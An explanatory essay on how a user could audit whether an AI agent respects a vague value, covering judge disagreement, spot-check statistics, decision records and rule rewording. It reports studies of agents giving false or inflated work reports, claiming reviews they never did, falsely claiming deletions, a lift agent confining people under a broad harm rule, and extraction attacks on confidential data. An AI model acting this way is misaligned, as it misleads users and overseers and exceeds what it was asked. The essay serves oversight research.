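The three judges found 9, 14 and 17 violations in the same 40 GPT-4o responses. The choice of prompts can't explain this difference, although another 40 responses might produce a larger or smaller one. If a company had promised a customer that violations would stay below 30%, GPT-4o would meet the promise under one judge and break it under the other two. OpenAI can't have trained this version of GPT-4o on the Model Spec text, because the model is from August 2024 and the text is from December 2025.

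The method of counting can affect the reported violation rate even more than the choice of judge. On the full set of prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 found violations in 36.2% of GPT-4o's responses to the strictest obligations. According to the same verdicts, GPT-4o broke 70.7% of those obligations at least once.

### When a ranking survives a change of judge

Rhodes and Singer found that the ranking of seven models by overall compliance score hardly changed with the choice of judge. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that two judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven models form 21 pairs. The judges Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 ordered all of them identically, for a tau of 1. Each differed from Claude Opus 4.5 on one pair, for a tau of (20 − 1) / 21 = 0.905. The two models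 in that pair were only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the score of one model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 depending on the judge.

Judges can disagree on scores and still rank the models in the same order. A strict judge gives nearly every model a lower score, and a shift that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. The average score was 0.098 lower with GPT-5.4 as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.037 higher with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

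The shifts weren't equal, though. Using Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge raised GPT-4o's score by 0.090 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.087, which changed the gap between them by almost 0.18. A change of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, so the result mainly supports rankings of models whose scores are far apart. The lower score for Gemini 2.5 Flash also counts against the suspicion that judges always favour their own developer's models.

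A ranking is also less secure when judges differ in their reading of a principle and not just in strictness. Take the consultant's three requests again. Agent A declines only the Thursday evening call and agent B only the Friday review, so both accept the call during the school play. If a violation means accepting something that the reading forbids, the judges would count:

| | "Evenings off" judge | "Weekly cap" judge | "Family first" judge |
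|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 violations | 1 violation | 1 violation |
| Agent B | 1 violation | 0 violations | 1 violation |

One judge prefers agent A, another prefers agent B and the third has no preference. Rhodes and Singer's judges applied fairly specific obligations taken from long documents, so their interpretations probably differed less than they would have with a four-word sentence. A ranking could help the consultant choose between products, but it wouldn't tell her whether her own agent kept to her principle.

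### Flawed text, weak judges or no single answer?

Judges can disagree because at least one of them is unreliable, because the principle is worded unclearly, or because more than one verdict is reasonable. A developer should replace an unreliable judge and reword an unclear principle, but neither change helps if more than one verdict is reasonable.

A judge may contradict itself across repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three judges each assessed a set of chatbot answers three times, and the most consistent judge gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. Randomness within each judge therefore explains some of the disagreement between judges, but apparently not all of it.

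A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. Comparing its ratings with people's can help reveal this. In *XYBench* (2026), human annotators agreed perfectly on emphasis, one of the qualities they rated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them in only 74% to 80% of cases. When people agree, the problem probably lies with the judge. The judge's reasons can also reveal a repeated mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that the small GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much in 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions written after them.

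The same study contains evidence that some provisions were unclear. Three of the strongest models still disagreed 191 times when they had detailed definitions, and the disagreements clustered around particular provisions. For example, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational material. When capable judges repeatedly split over the same clause and each can cite the text in support, the clause is the likely cause. The best way to confirm this would be to rewrite the clause and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

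The third explanation is the easiest to overlook, because most studies make judges choose one verdict. Suppose two people both think "compliant" and "non-compliant" reasonably describe the Thursday call. If each has to choose one and does so at random, they will disagree half the time despite holding the same view. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. If most careful raters select both, the question has no single answer under the principle as written.

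They also show that ignoring this can lead to choosing the wrong judge. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the one that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

| Likely cause | What careful people do | What should reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable judge | Agree with each other | A better judge |
| Unclear text | Disagree, and each can cite the text | Clearer wording |
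| No single answer | Call both verdicts reasonable | A decision by whoever wrote the principle |

The last two rows can overlap, since the author's decision usually leads to new wording. For a personal principle, the author is the user. If the consultant immediately says that the Thursday call was fine, her sentence left out something she already knew. If she has to think about it, or answers differently next week, she had no settled view for the judges to find.

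In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the judges cite the document but disagree about what it requires, which suggests that the text is unclear. But the study didn't compare the judges with people on the same responses, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from weak judges. Ahmed and colleagues did ask people, who agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The statements may be unclear, or the people, who were paid by the hour, may have read them quickly.

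Rhodes and Singer's data suggest that agreement also depends on the behaviour being judged. The judges agreed on 82% to 85% of responses from the two Claude models but on only 64% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers think weaker models produce more borderline responses. If so, a vague principle can look clear as long as the agent behaves well, because judges disagree mainly about borderline cases. For example, if an agent never booked anything after 16:00, the consultant's judges would have little to disagree about, even if they interpreted her sentence in three different ways.

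## How could a user audit an agent that was told to respect a value?

After a month, the consultant wants to know whether her agent has respected her work-life balance. Outside judges might disagree, but she wrote the principle, so she decides to judge for herself. She plans to list every decision the agent made about her time, choose an interpretation of the principle, mark the decisions that violate it, and calculate the share that don't.

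Over four weeks the agent made 40 decisions, accepting 30 requests and declining 10. Her three readings give these results:

| Reading | What it condemns | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings off | 9 of 40 decisions | 77.5% |
| Weekly cap | No single decision, but 1 week in 4 | 100% of decisions, 75% of weeks |
| Family first | 2 of 40 decisions | 95% |

As in the earlier example with three requests, the score depends on how the value is interpreted, so she has to choose an interpretation before she counts. Otherwise her mood could influence the choice, and the company that sells the agent could use whichever interpretation helps its advertising.

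The percentages also depend on which decisions she includes. Of the 40 requests, 28 were for the daytime and could not have violated the "evenings off" reading. The other 12 were for an evening, and the agent accepted 9 of them, so it kept to that reading for only 25% of the evening requests. Another 40 daytime invitations would have raised the overall score from 77.5% to almost 89% without giving her any more free evenings.

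### Values that only a pattern can violate

The Friday review discussed earlier was easy to judge under "weekly cap" because she had already worked 45 hours. In the month she is auditing, the agent accepted most meetings well in advance, and it never accepted one that took a week's booked hours above 45. But the meetings in the third week needed preparation and several overran, so she worked 49 hours. The agent could have kept her under the cap by declining a few of those meetings, but there was no particular one it should have declined.

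A user can audit a value one decision at a time if approving every decision separately guarantees that the whole month is acceptable. "Evenings off" passes this test, because if no single decision added evening work, the agent added none all month. "Weekly cap" fails it, as does any value that concerns a total, a proportion or fairness between people. For example, an agent told to treat a user's clients equally can give one client the better slot on Tuesday without wronging anyone, but it wrongs the others if it gives that client the better slot 15 times out of 16.

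To audit such a value, she also has to choose a period, because her sentence leaves open whether to count hours by calendar week or over any seven days in a row. Suppose she works 5, 5, 10, 12 and 12 hours from Monday to Friday, then 12, 12, 8, 6 and 6 the week after. Each calendar week comes to 44 hours, which is within the cap, but from the first Wednesday to the following Tuesday she works 58 hours.

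A single month is also a small sample, since one more bad week would lower her score from 75% to 50%. She would need several months of data to tell whether a low score came from carelessness by the agent or from bad luck. She would also have to decide how much of the extra work the agent caused, since she books some meetings herself.

### What the calendar leaves out

The calendar is an incomplete list of the agent's decisions. It shows the 30 requests the agent accepted but, depending on the software, may not show the 10 it declined. If the agent moved a call to another week before anyone sent an invitation, the calendar has no record of that decision. If the user judged "evenings off" from the calendar alone, she would find 9 breaches in 30 decisions, a compliance rate of 70%.

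She would also miss the opposite mistake, such as the agent turning down a new client's request for Tuesday morning for no good reason. Declining a request violates none of her readings, so an agent that refused everything would score 100%. Her audit needs a separate count of the requests she wishes the agent had accepted.

To recognise those, she has to know what she would have chosen herself, which isn't in any record. At the end of the month she also knows how each call went, information the agent didn't have when it accepted. She will be inclined to approve of the Thursday call if it led to a contract, and she may call it a breach if the client talked about his holiday for an hour. To avoid this, she could answer a few requests each week before she looks at the agent's decisions. The outcomes can't affect those answers, but she would be doing some of the work she delegated.

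The consultant's standard for her evenings may also change once she sees what the agent does. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent, and several changed their goals after seeing some of its results. One had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough". If the consultant writes down her interpretation in March and revises it in April, she can at least judge the agent's March decisions by the one she held then.

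### Can she take the agent's word for it?

A user could save a lot of effort by asking the agent for a monthly report. The best evidence on whether such reports are accurate comes from coding agents, because their software logs every action and researchers can compare the logs with what the agent reported.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent said a change had fixed a database error, but the same error came back at the next start. An agent managing a calendar could similarly report "I protected your evenings this month" when it had not.

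Agents also claim to have checked files they never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows and to report the scope of their review. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line found only in that file, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file.

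The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower for calendar tasks. But the consultant's agent could easily write "I checked your family commitments first" without having opened the family calendar. She would find out only from a log of its tool calls.

Honest reports also omit a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. That is partly unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A bigger problem for an audit is that the further an agent had departed from its announced plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The comparison is coarse, because it reduces plans, reports and logs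 to six types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, if the consultant's agent announces on Monday that it will keep her evenings free and then accepts two evening calls, she shouldn't rely on its Friday summary to mention them.

Users notice such misreporting in everyday work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of failed delegation, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent gave a false account of its actions.

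Another model can catch many false claims if it has the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the agent's recorded actions. On 419 reports, its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06%. The same underlying model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers only asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The consultant could use a detector like this to check whether the agent opened the family calendar, but not to decide whether a call at 18:30 is compatible with work-life balance.

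### Why stated reasons are weaker evidence

A log of the agent's tool use can confirm that it accepted the call, but doesn't contain the reason. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, notes that the law requires human agents to tell their principals relevant facts, and argues that AI agents can't do this reliably because they lack dependable access to their own workings. It cites an experiment in which the position of the correct option in earlier examples influenced models' answers, but the models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned it. The PocketOS agent's written confession may likewise leave out what caused its actions.

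A loose principle makes the problem worse because it can justify many different actions. The agent can say that it accepted the Thursday call to keep Friday afternoon free, declined it to protect her evening, or moved it to 07:30 to save the evening for her family. Each explanation may be true, but because the agent could have defended any of these actions, its explanation is little evidence that the principle guided its choice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the system that acted may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify its action.

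She can test a stated reason in two ways. If the agent accepted Thursday's call because the client said it was urgent, she can look for urgent evening calls that it declined. She can also copy her calendar and give the agent the same invitation without the word "urgent". If it still accepts in most of several attempts, urgency probably wasn't the reason. This test is more convincing than asking the agent to explain itself again, but few users would do it for one phone call.

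### How much a spot check can show

Few people would review every decision each month, so suppose a user checks a random sample of 20. If 5% of the agent's decisions are breaches, about 36% of such audits would find no breaches (0.95^20).

This calculation assumes that she draws from a very large number of decisions. In a single month with 40 decisions, a 5% breach rate means two breaches, and if she checks half the decisions, she will miss both with probability (20 × 19) / (40 × 39), or about 24%. For a longer period, the table gives a good approximation. The last column shows the highest breach rate that would still produce a sample with no breaches at least 5% of the time.

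| Decisions checked | Chance of missing every breach at a 5% rate | Breach rate that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

An agent that gets one decision in seven wrong could still produce a sample of 20 with no breaches. If the agent breaches the value in 5% of its decisions, the user would have to check 59 of them, about six weeks' worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

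These figures also hold only if she recognises every breach she looks at, and people often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure. When a defect passed the available checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. A wrongly accepted call resembles the second kind of defect, because the calendar looks orderly with the call in it. If the consultant recognises only half the breaches in her sample, the chance that she finds none rises from 36% to 60%.

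She can find more breaches by choosing which decisions to check. Reviewing all 12 evening requests would reveal all 9 breaches of "evenings off", while a random 20 requests from the month would include only about six of the 12. But she can only target problems she has thought of. If she checks only evening meetings, she won't find the flight that the agent booked for Sunday afternoon, so she needs some random checks as well. She also can't test the weekly cap by sampling single decisions, because she has to add up all the hours in a week.

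### What a decision record should contain

A better audit starts before the month does, with software that keeps a record of each decision. For the Thursday call, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading adopted | No work after 18:00, unless the client has no other time that week |
| Alternatives rejected | Decline; offer Friday at 09:00; ask the user |
| Evidence used | Client's email of Wednesday 11:05; family calendar for Thursday |
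| Action taken | Accepted on Wednesday at 11:07 and sent a confirmation |

The main benefit comes from the first field. "Did the agent respect my work-life balance?" has no agreed answer, but she can use the record to ask whether the agent followed the interpretation it adopted and whether she agrees with that interpretation. If the agent records "no work after 18:00" and then accepts a routine call at 19:00, anyone can see the inconsistency without knowing what balance means to her. If the agent followed its interpretation and she dislikes the result, it misread her and she should correct the interpretation.

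The rejected alternatives show whether the agent considered asking her. The evidence field lets her open the client's email and check whether he really had no other time. It also helps her avoid judging the agent on information that arrived later, because it shows what was available when the agent decided.

The agent should write down its reading before it acts, so that it can't choose one to fit the result. The calendar software should fill in the action and the list of files opened, since it logs these as they happen and the agent can't embellish them. Declined requests need the same record as accepted ones, and a running total of hours would let her audit the weekly cap. (Software can also use links between instructions and actions to check an action before it runs.)

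Even a complete record of this kind may not explain a decision. The model writes the first two fields, and the interpretation it records may not be the one that determined its choice. The record may also leave out the developer's instructions. Cheong and colleagues note that without internal logs or developer prompts, outsiders can't tell whether harm came from poor testing, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. For instance, the consultant's records might not show that her firm had told the agent to accept all client calls.

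### Do records help the people who read them?

Records help somewhat, but they can make reviewers too confident. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants had the agent's ordinary trace, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

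The researchers then tested three shorter displays on 12 people, who judged whether finished answers were correct. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The consultant could make the same mistake, because an agent can easily describe a reasonable process for following a vague value.

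The list of requirements and assumptions comes closest to a decision record. In a final study, another 12 people used a version of it linked to the full trace and compared it with the ordinary trace:

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

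With so few people, the gains in accuracy and speed could be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence is the largest effect, though its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this increase. They had prepared the lists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, so false claims got ticks too. This is a good reason to have the calendar software, not the agent, record what happened.

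*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested records on models instead of people. Eight models read 100 coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something, and tried to find the decision that the user should have checked. One version of the log was grouped by the user's demand, the agent's action and its response, with references to the original entries. Seven of the eight models scored higher with this version, but the best score was only 0.518 out of 1. The consultant could have a second model pick out decisions for her to review, but on this evidence it would miss many of the ones she cares about.

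Both studies used tasks with fairly definite targets, such as a correct answer or a decision that a user had complained about, so they don't show whether a record helps people judge if an agent respected a value. Experienced users also don't depend on records alone. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reviewed work afterwards, but they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it while it ran.

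### The privacy cost of keeping records

A useful decision record contains more private information than the calendar it describes. The calendar may show only that the consultant is busy at 15:00, while the record may show that the agent declined a call because her son had a therapy appointment. It may also quote a client's email about his illness without his consent. If her employer runs the agent, her manager may be able to read all of this.

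The agent itself could also reveal confidential information. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) gave agents private profiles with instructions about what to keep confidential, then had another model try to extract a protected fact through conversation. In one scenario, the agent had to arrange an interview from a calendar that included confidential meetings. It could share free slots but not details of other job interviews. Across the tests, the attacking model succeeded in up to 75% of conversations. An ordinary client isn't running such an attack, but a calendar agent regularly talks to strangers.

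Das and colleagues also count it as a leak when an agent discloses details that let someone infer private information. An agent that mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions has revealed a probable diagnosis of depression without naming it. A year of reasons for declining calls could reveal a family's problems in the same way, even if each reason looks harmless on its own.

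The consultant can reduce the risk by storing the records where the agent that writes to clients can't read them. That agent needs the current interpretation of her principle, but not last month's evidence. The record can also link to an email instead of copying it, or give the reason as "family commitment" without details, although vaguer entries are harder to check. She should delete old records through the software rather than by asking the agent. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in its current context.

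Deleting records also limits what she can audit later. If she keeps full records for a month and after that only her daily hours, she can still check the weekly cap for the whole year without keeping her clients' emails. But if she decides in June that balance had meant putting family first all along, she can no longer check whether the agent did that in January.

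## Can better wording make readers agree?

The consultant needs detailed records partly because her four-word instruction can be read in several ways. If she could word it so that every competent reader reached the same verdict, she would have less to record and check. People who draft laws have the same aim, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two legal techniques on rules for AI. One is to tell judges how to interpret a rule, and the other is to rewrite it.

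### Measuring disagreement about a single case

He and colleagues start from a set of "reasonable interpreters". By their definition, an interpreter is reasonable if it relies on the text of the rule, has a legal or practical basis for its method, and doesn't contradict itself. Each interpreter decides whether a response complied with the rule. The researchers then calculate the *entropy* of the verdicts, a measure of how divided they are. If a share *p* of the interpreters says yes and the rest say no:

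entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. Five judges can divide in only three ways:

| Verdicts | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 bits |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 bits |

For the 4 to 1 split, the sum is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72.

Kappa measures agreement over a whole set of verdicts, but researchers can calculate entropy for each response and see which ones readers disagree about. Averaging entropy over many responses gives a score for the rule. Entropy doesn't correct for chance agreement, and a lone dissenter raises it by the same amount whether he is right or wrong.

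### How often the judges split

The rules were 56 statements about what a response must do, which He and colleagues adapted from the principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots against each rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judge models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86% about a rule that the response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

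These figures probably exaggerate how ambiguous the constitution was in use. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one judge may fail the answer because it never mentions equality, and another may pass it because it violates nobody's rights. The judges had to answer yes or no and couldn't say that the rule didn't apply. Anthropic had also worded the original rules as a choice between two responses, and it is often easier to decide which response is better on some quality than whether a single response has enough of it.

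The researchers also tested whether the models read rules narrowly or broadly by default. They asked each model to judge the same responses three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad verdicts differed, they checked which one matched the verdict given without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though not for every rule. For example, most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity narrowly.

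"Broad" here means applying the rule according to its purpose, even when that departs from its wording. A broad reading can be more permissive than a literal one. It would let the consultant go to her birthday dinner despite a rule against meetings after 18:00. But it can also lead an agent to do far more than anyone asked. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and was given Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go out during a deadly epidemic, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. The paper reports that it eventually let them go, but the printed transcript ends after 16 hours with the doors still closed. An agent that blocks out lunch hours to protect its user's balance makes a milder version of the same mistake.

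### Telling judges how to read

Courts narrow disagreement with canons of construction, which are conventions for interpreting legal texts. He and colleagues adapted ten from *Reading Law* (2012), by the judge Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner, and added the narrow and broad approaches. They tested each of these 12 strategies by giving it to all five judges and measuring the average entropy over 5,000 conversations. To limit computing, they used only the five rules that had divided the judges most.

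| What the response must do | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
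| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Negative Implication treats a list as complete, so anything missing from it is outside the rule. Surplus Meaning requires every word to add something. Harmonization means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't contradict each other. Omitted Case bars extending a rule to situations its text doesn't cover. Consistent Usage gives a repeated word the same meaning each time.

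Guidance usually helped, but no strategy was best for every rule. Negative Implication reduced disagreement the most for two rules and the least for another. Surplus Meaning had the lowest average disagreement across all five rules, at 0.52 bits compared with 0.67 without guidance. Much disagreement remained. A conversation that splits five judges adds at most 0.97 bits, so an average of 0.55 bits means they still disagreed in at least 57% of conversations.

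Restricting the permitted methods can increase entropy, although He and colleagues reason that it can't because fewer interpretations remain. For example, five interpreters who split 4 to 1 have an entropy of 0.72, but if a restriction removes three of the majority, the remaining two split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. The researchers acknowledge that some strategies didn't help in practice, and two of the worst results in the table are slightly above the result without guidance.

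Most of these strategies need more text than the consultant's principle provides. "Respect my work-life balance" contains no list, repeated term or clauses to reconcile. The broad approach seems more promising, but it requires a judge to decide what the consultant wanted the principle to achieve, and her three readings differ on that point.

He et al. point out that courts can consult records of why lawmakers passed a statute, while AI constitutions have no such record. A user who writes "respect my work-life balance" could give her reason in one more sentence, such as "I keep agreeing to evening calls and want to stop". That would help a reader who interprets the principle broadly far more than an instruction to consider its purpose.

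Telling the models to read a rule broadly or narrowly changed many of their judgements, even though the rule and the response stayed the same. A company that chooses the interpretive strategy for an audit of its own agent therefore partly determines the result.

### Rewriting the rule until the judges agree

The second technique changes the text of the rules and keeps the judges the same. He et al. simulated 12 interpreters by giving one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model then proposed new versions of the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most.

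In the simpler method, the researchers gave the small model three conversations that had caused disagreement, and it wrote ten revisions. They kept the revision with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round improved the result by less than 0.01. In the other method, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward based on agreement among the interpreters and 20% on similarity to the original wording, measured by how many characters had changed.

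The table shows the revisions that the researchers selected, with the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations. Each begins "Your response must".

| Original | Entropy | Revision | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, family and property | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
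| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

(The table shortens the lists of rights and wrongs.)

The drop is large, but three of the five revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition. An answer about spreadsheets neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so interpreters can disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it plainly complies with the revision. The new rule is probably clearer because it requires less.

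Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the meaning. A revision passed if most of them thought it had largely kept the original meaning and their average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was above zero. All five revisions from a model trained on the five rules together passed, though the torture rule scored lowest, at 0.43. The simpler method passed for only one of the five rules. It changed "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which leaves interpreters little to disagree about because anyone can tell whether an answer contains a song.

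The reward for similar wording prevents changes as drastic as this one, but it measures similarity in characters, not meaning. Changing "Accept evening calls" to "Except evening calls" replaces only two letters but reverses the meaning.

### Three rewrites of the consultant's principle

The same method shows what the consultant would gain and lose by making her principle more precise. Suppose five judges consider five requests. Two read her principle as "evenings off", two as "weekly cap" and one as "family first". If she decided on each request herself, she would decline the Thursday call and the call during her son's play, and accept the other three.

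She rewrites the principle in three rounds:

1. "Decline work meetings in the evening."
2. "Decline every invitation that runs past 18:00."
3. "Decline work calls and meetings that start at 18:00 or later, and anything that clashes with the family calendar."

The table shows how many of the five judges think each version requires the agent to decline. The last column counts the requests on which the majority agrees with her.

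| Version | Thursday call, 18:30 | Friday review after 45 hours | Call during school play | Her birthday dinner, 19:00 | Monday call, 17:15 to 18:15 | Average entropy | Majority matches her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 3 of 5 |
| Round 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 4 of 5 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

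The first rewrite rules out the weekly cap and settles the Thursday call. It also removes the only protection for the school play, a protection one judge had found in the original. The judges still disagree about Monday, because a call that ends at 18:15 may or may not count as an evening meeting.

In the second round she replaces "evening" with a time and drops the troublesome word "work". The judges now agree about everything, including that she should miss her own birthday dinner and turn down a Monday call she wanted to take. This version matches her wishes less often than the vague sentence she started with, but a program that only minimised entropy would stop here.

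The second and third versions both have an entropy of 0, so the measure can't distinguish them. She found the third version by comparing the judges' verdicts with her own, which an automatic rewriter couldn't have done without asking her. It may also fit these five requests better than the next five. The judges will disagree about a dinner with a client at 19:00, because it is unclear whether that is a work meeting. The rule also allows the agent to book a flight on Sunday afternoon, or to accept a client call at 17:55 that could last all evening.

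### Whose reading do the judges share?

He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent, which their score doesn't measure. The seven people who checked the revisions compared two texts, and none of them could say what Anthropic had meant by the first. A developer could add a term for intent to the score by asking the author to decide a set of cases and penalising any rewrite that contradicts her decisions, as the consultant did informally in round 3.

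Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, as it did with the CPR instructions. Models can share mistakes because they learn from similar text. If every model assumes that a consultant who writes "balance" in her instructions wants free evenings, the entropy of their interpretations is 0 whether she wants that or only wants to protect her weekends.

Agreement also may not carry over to a different model. In the rewriting experiment, a single model played all 12 interpreters, both when the researchers selected the revisions and when they tested them. The rules about torture and freedom of thought were among the five that most divided these simulated interpreters, but they divided the five separate models in only 24% and 21% of conversations. The rule about equality split the separate models in 94% of conversations, although it was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model changed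 its strategy. The 12 strategies therefore seem to miss much of what makes different models disagree.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes another study in which different models applying the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. Its researchers concluded that principles can be evaluated only together with their interpreters. Wording that the consultant has tested on her present agent may therefore produce different behavior after the company replaces the underlying model.

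Wording still matters outside the laboratory. According to the same paper, Hall and Paschal (2026) had language models score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The scores helped predict which contracts traders later disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores would rank them correctly about 75% of the time. A user could similarly have a model check a principle for unclear terms before she relies on it, although a clearly worded principle can still be the wrong one.

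### Adding decided examples

The consultant could show the agent some decisions she considers right instead of trying to define "balance" more precisely. Caputo (2026) argues for this approach in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares AI models with judges. He wrote most of it in 2024 and reports no experiments of his own.

Caputo starts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback that an AI gives on the basis of written principles. A short principle can work surprisingly well. Anthropic's researchers found that a model trained only to do roughly what is "good for humanity" was fairly well behaved. But they warned that the AI has to interpret such a principle itself, drawing on its training data in ways that are hard to predict. Adding rules of interpretation can't fully solve this because, as Hart observed, those rules are themselves general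 rules in ordinary language and need interpreting too.

Caputo therefore wants developers to supplement principles with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many settings and cultures. In some of the cases, two principles should conflict, so that the decisions also show which takes priority. People who can't agree on what fairness means may still agree about a given case. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Similarly, the consultant may know that she wants to decline Thursday's call before she can explain why.

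Examples are more specific than principles, but they don't show which of their details matter. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which of its features he should copy. Sunstein concedes that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so reasoning by analogy needs some idea of which similarities matter.

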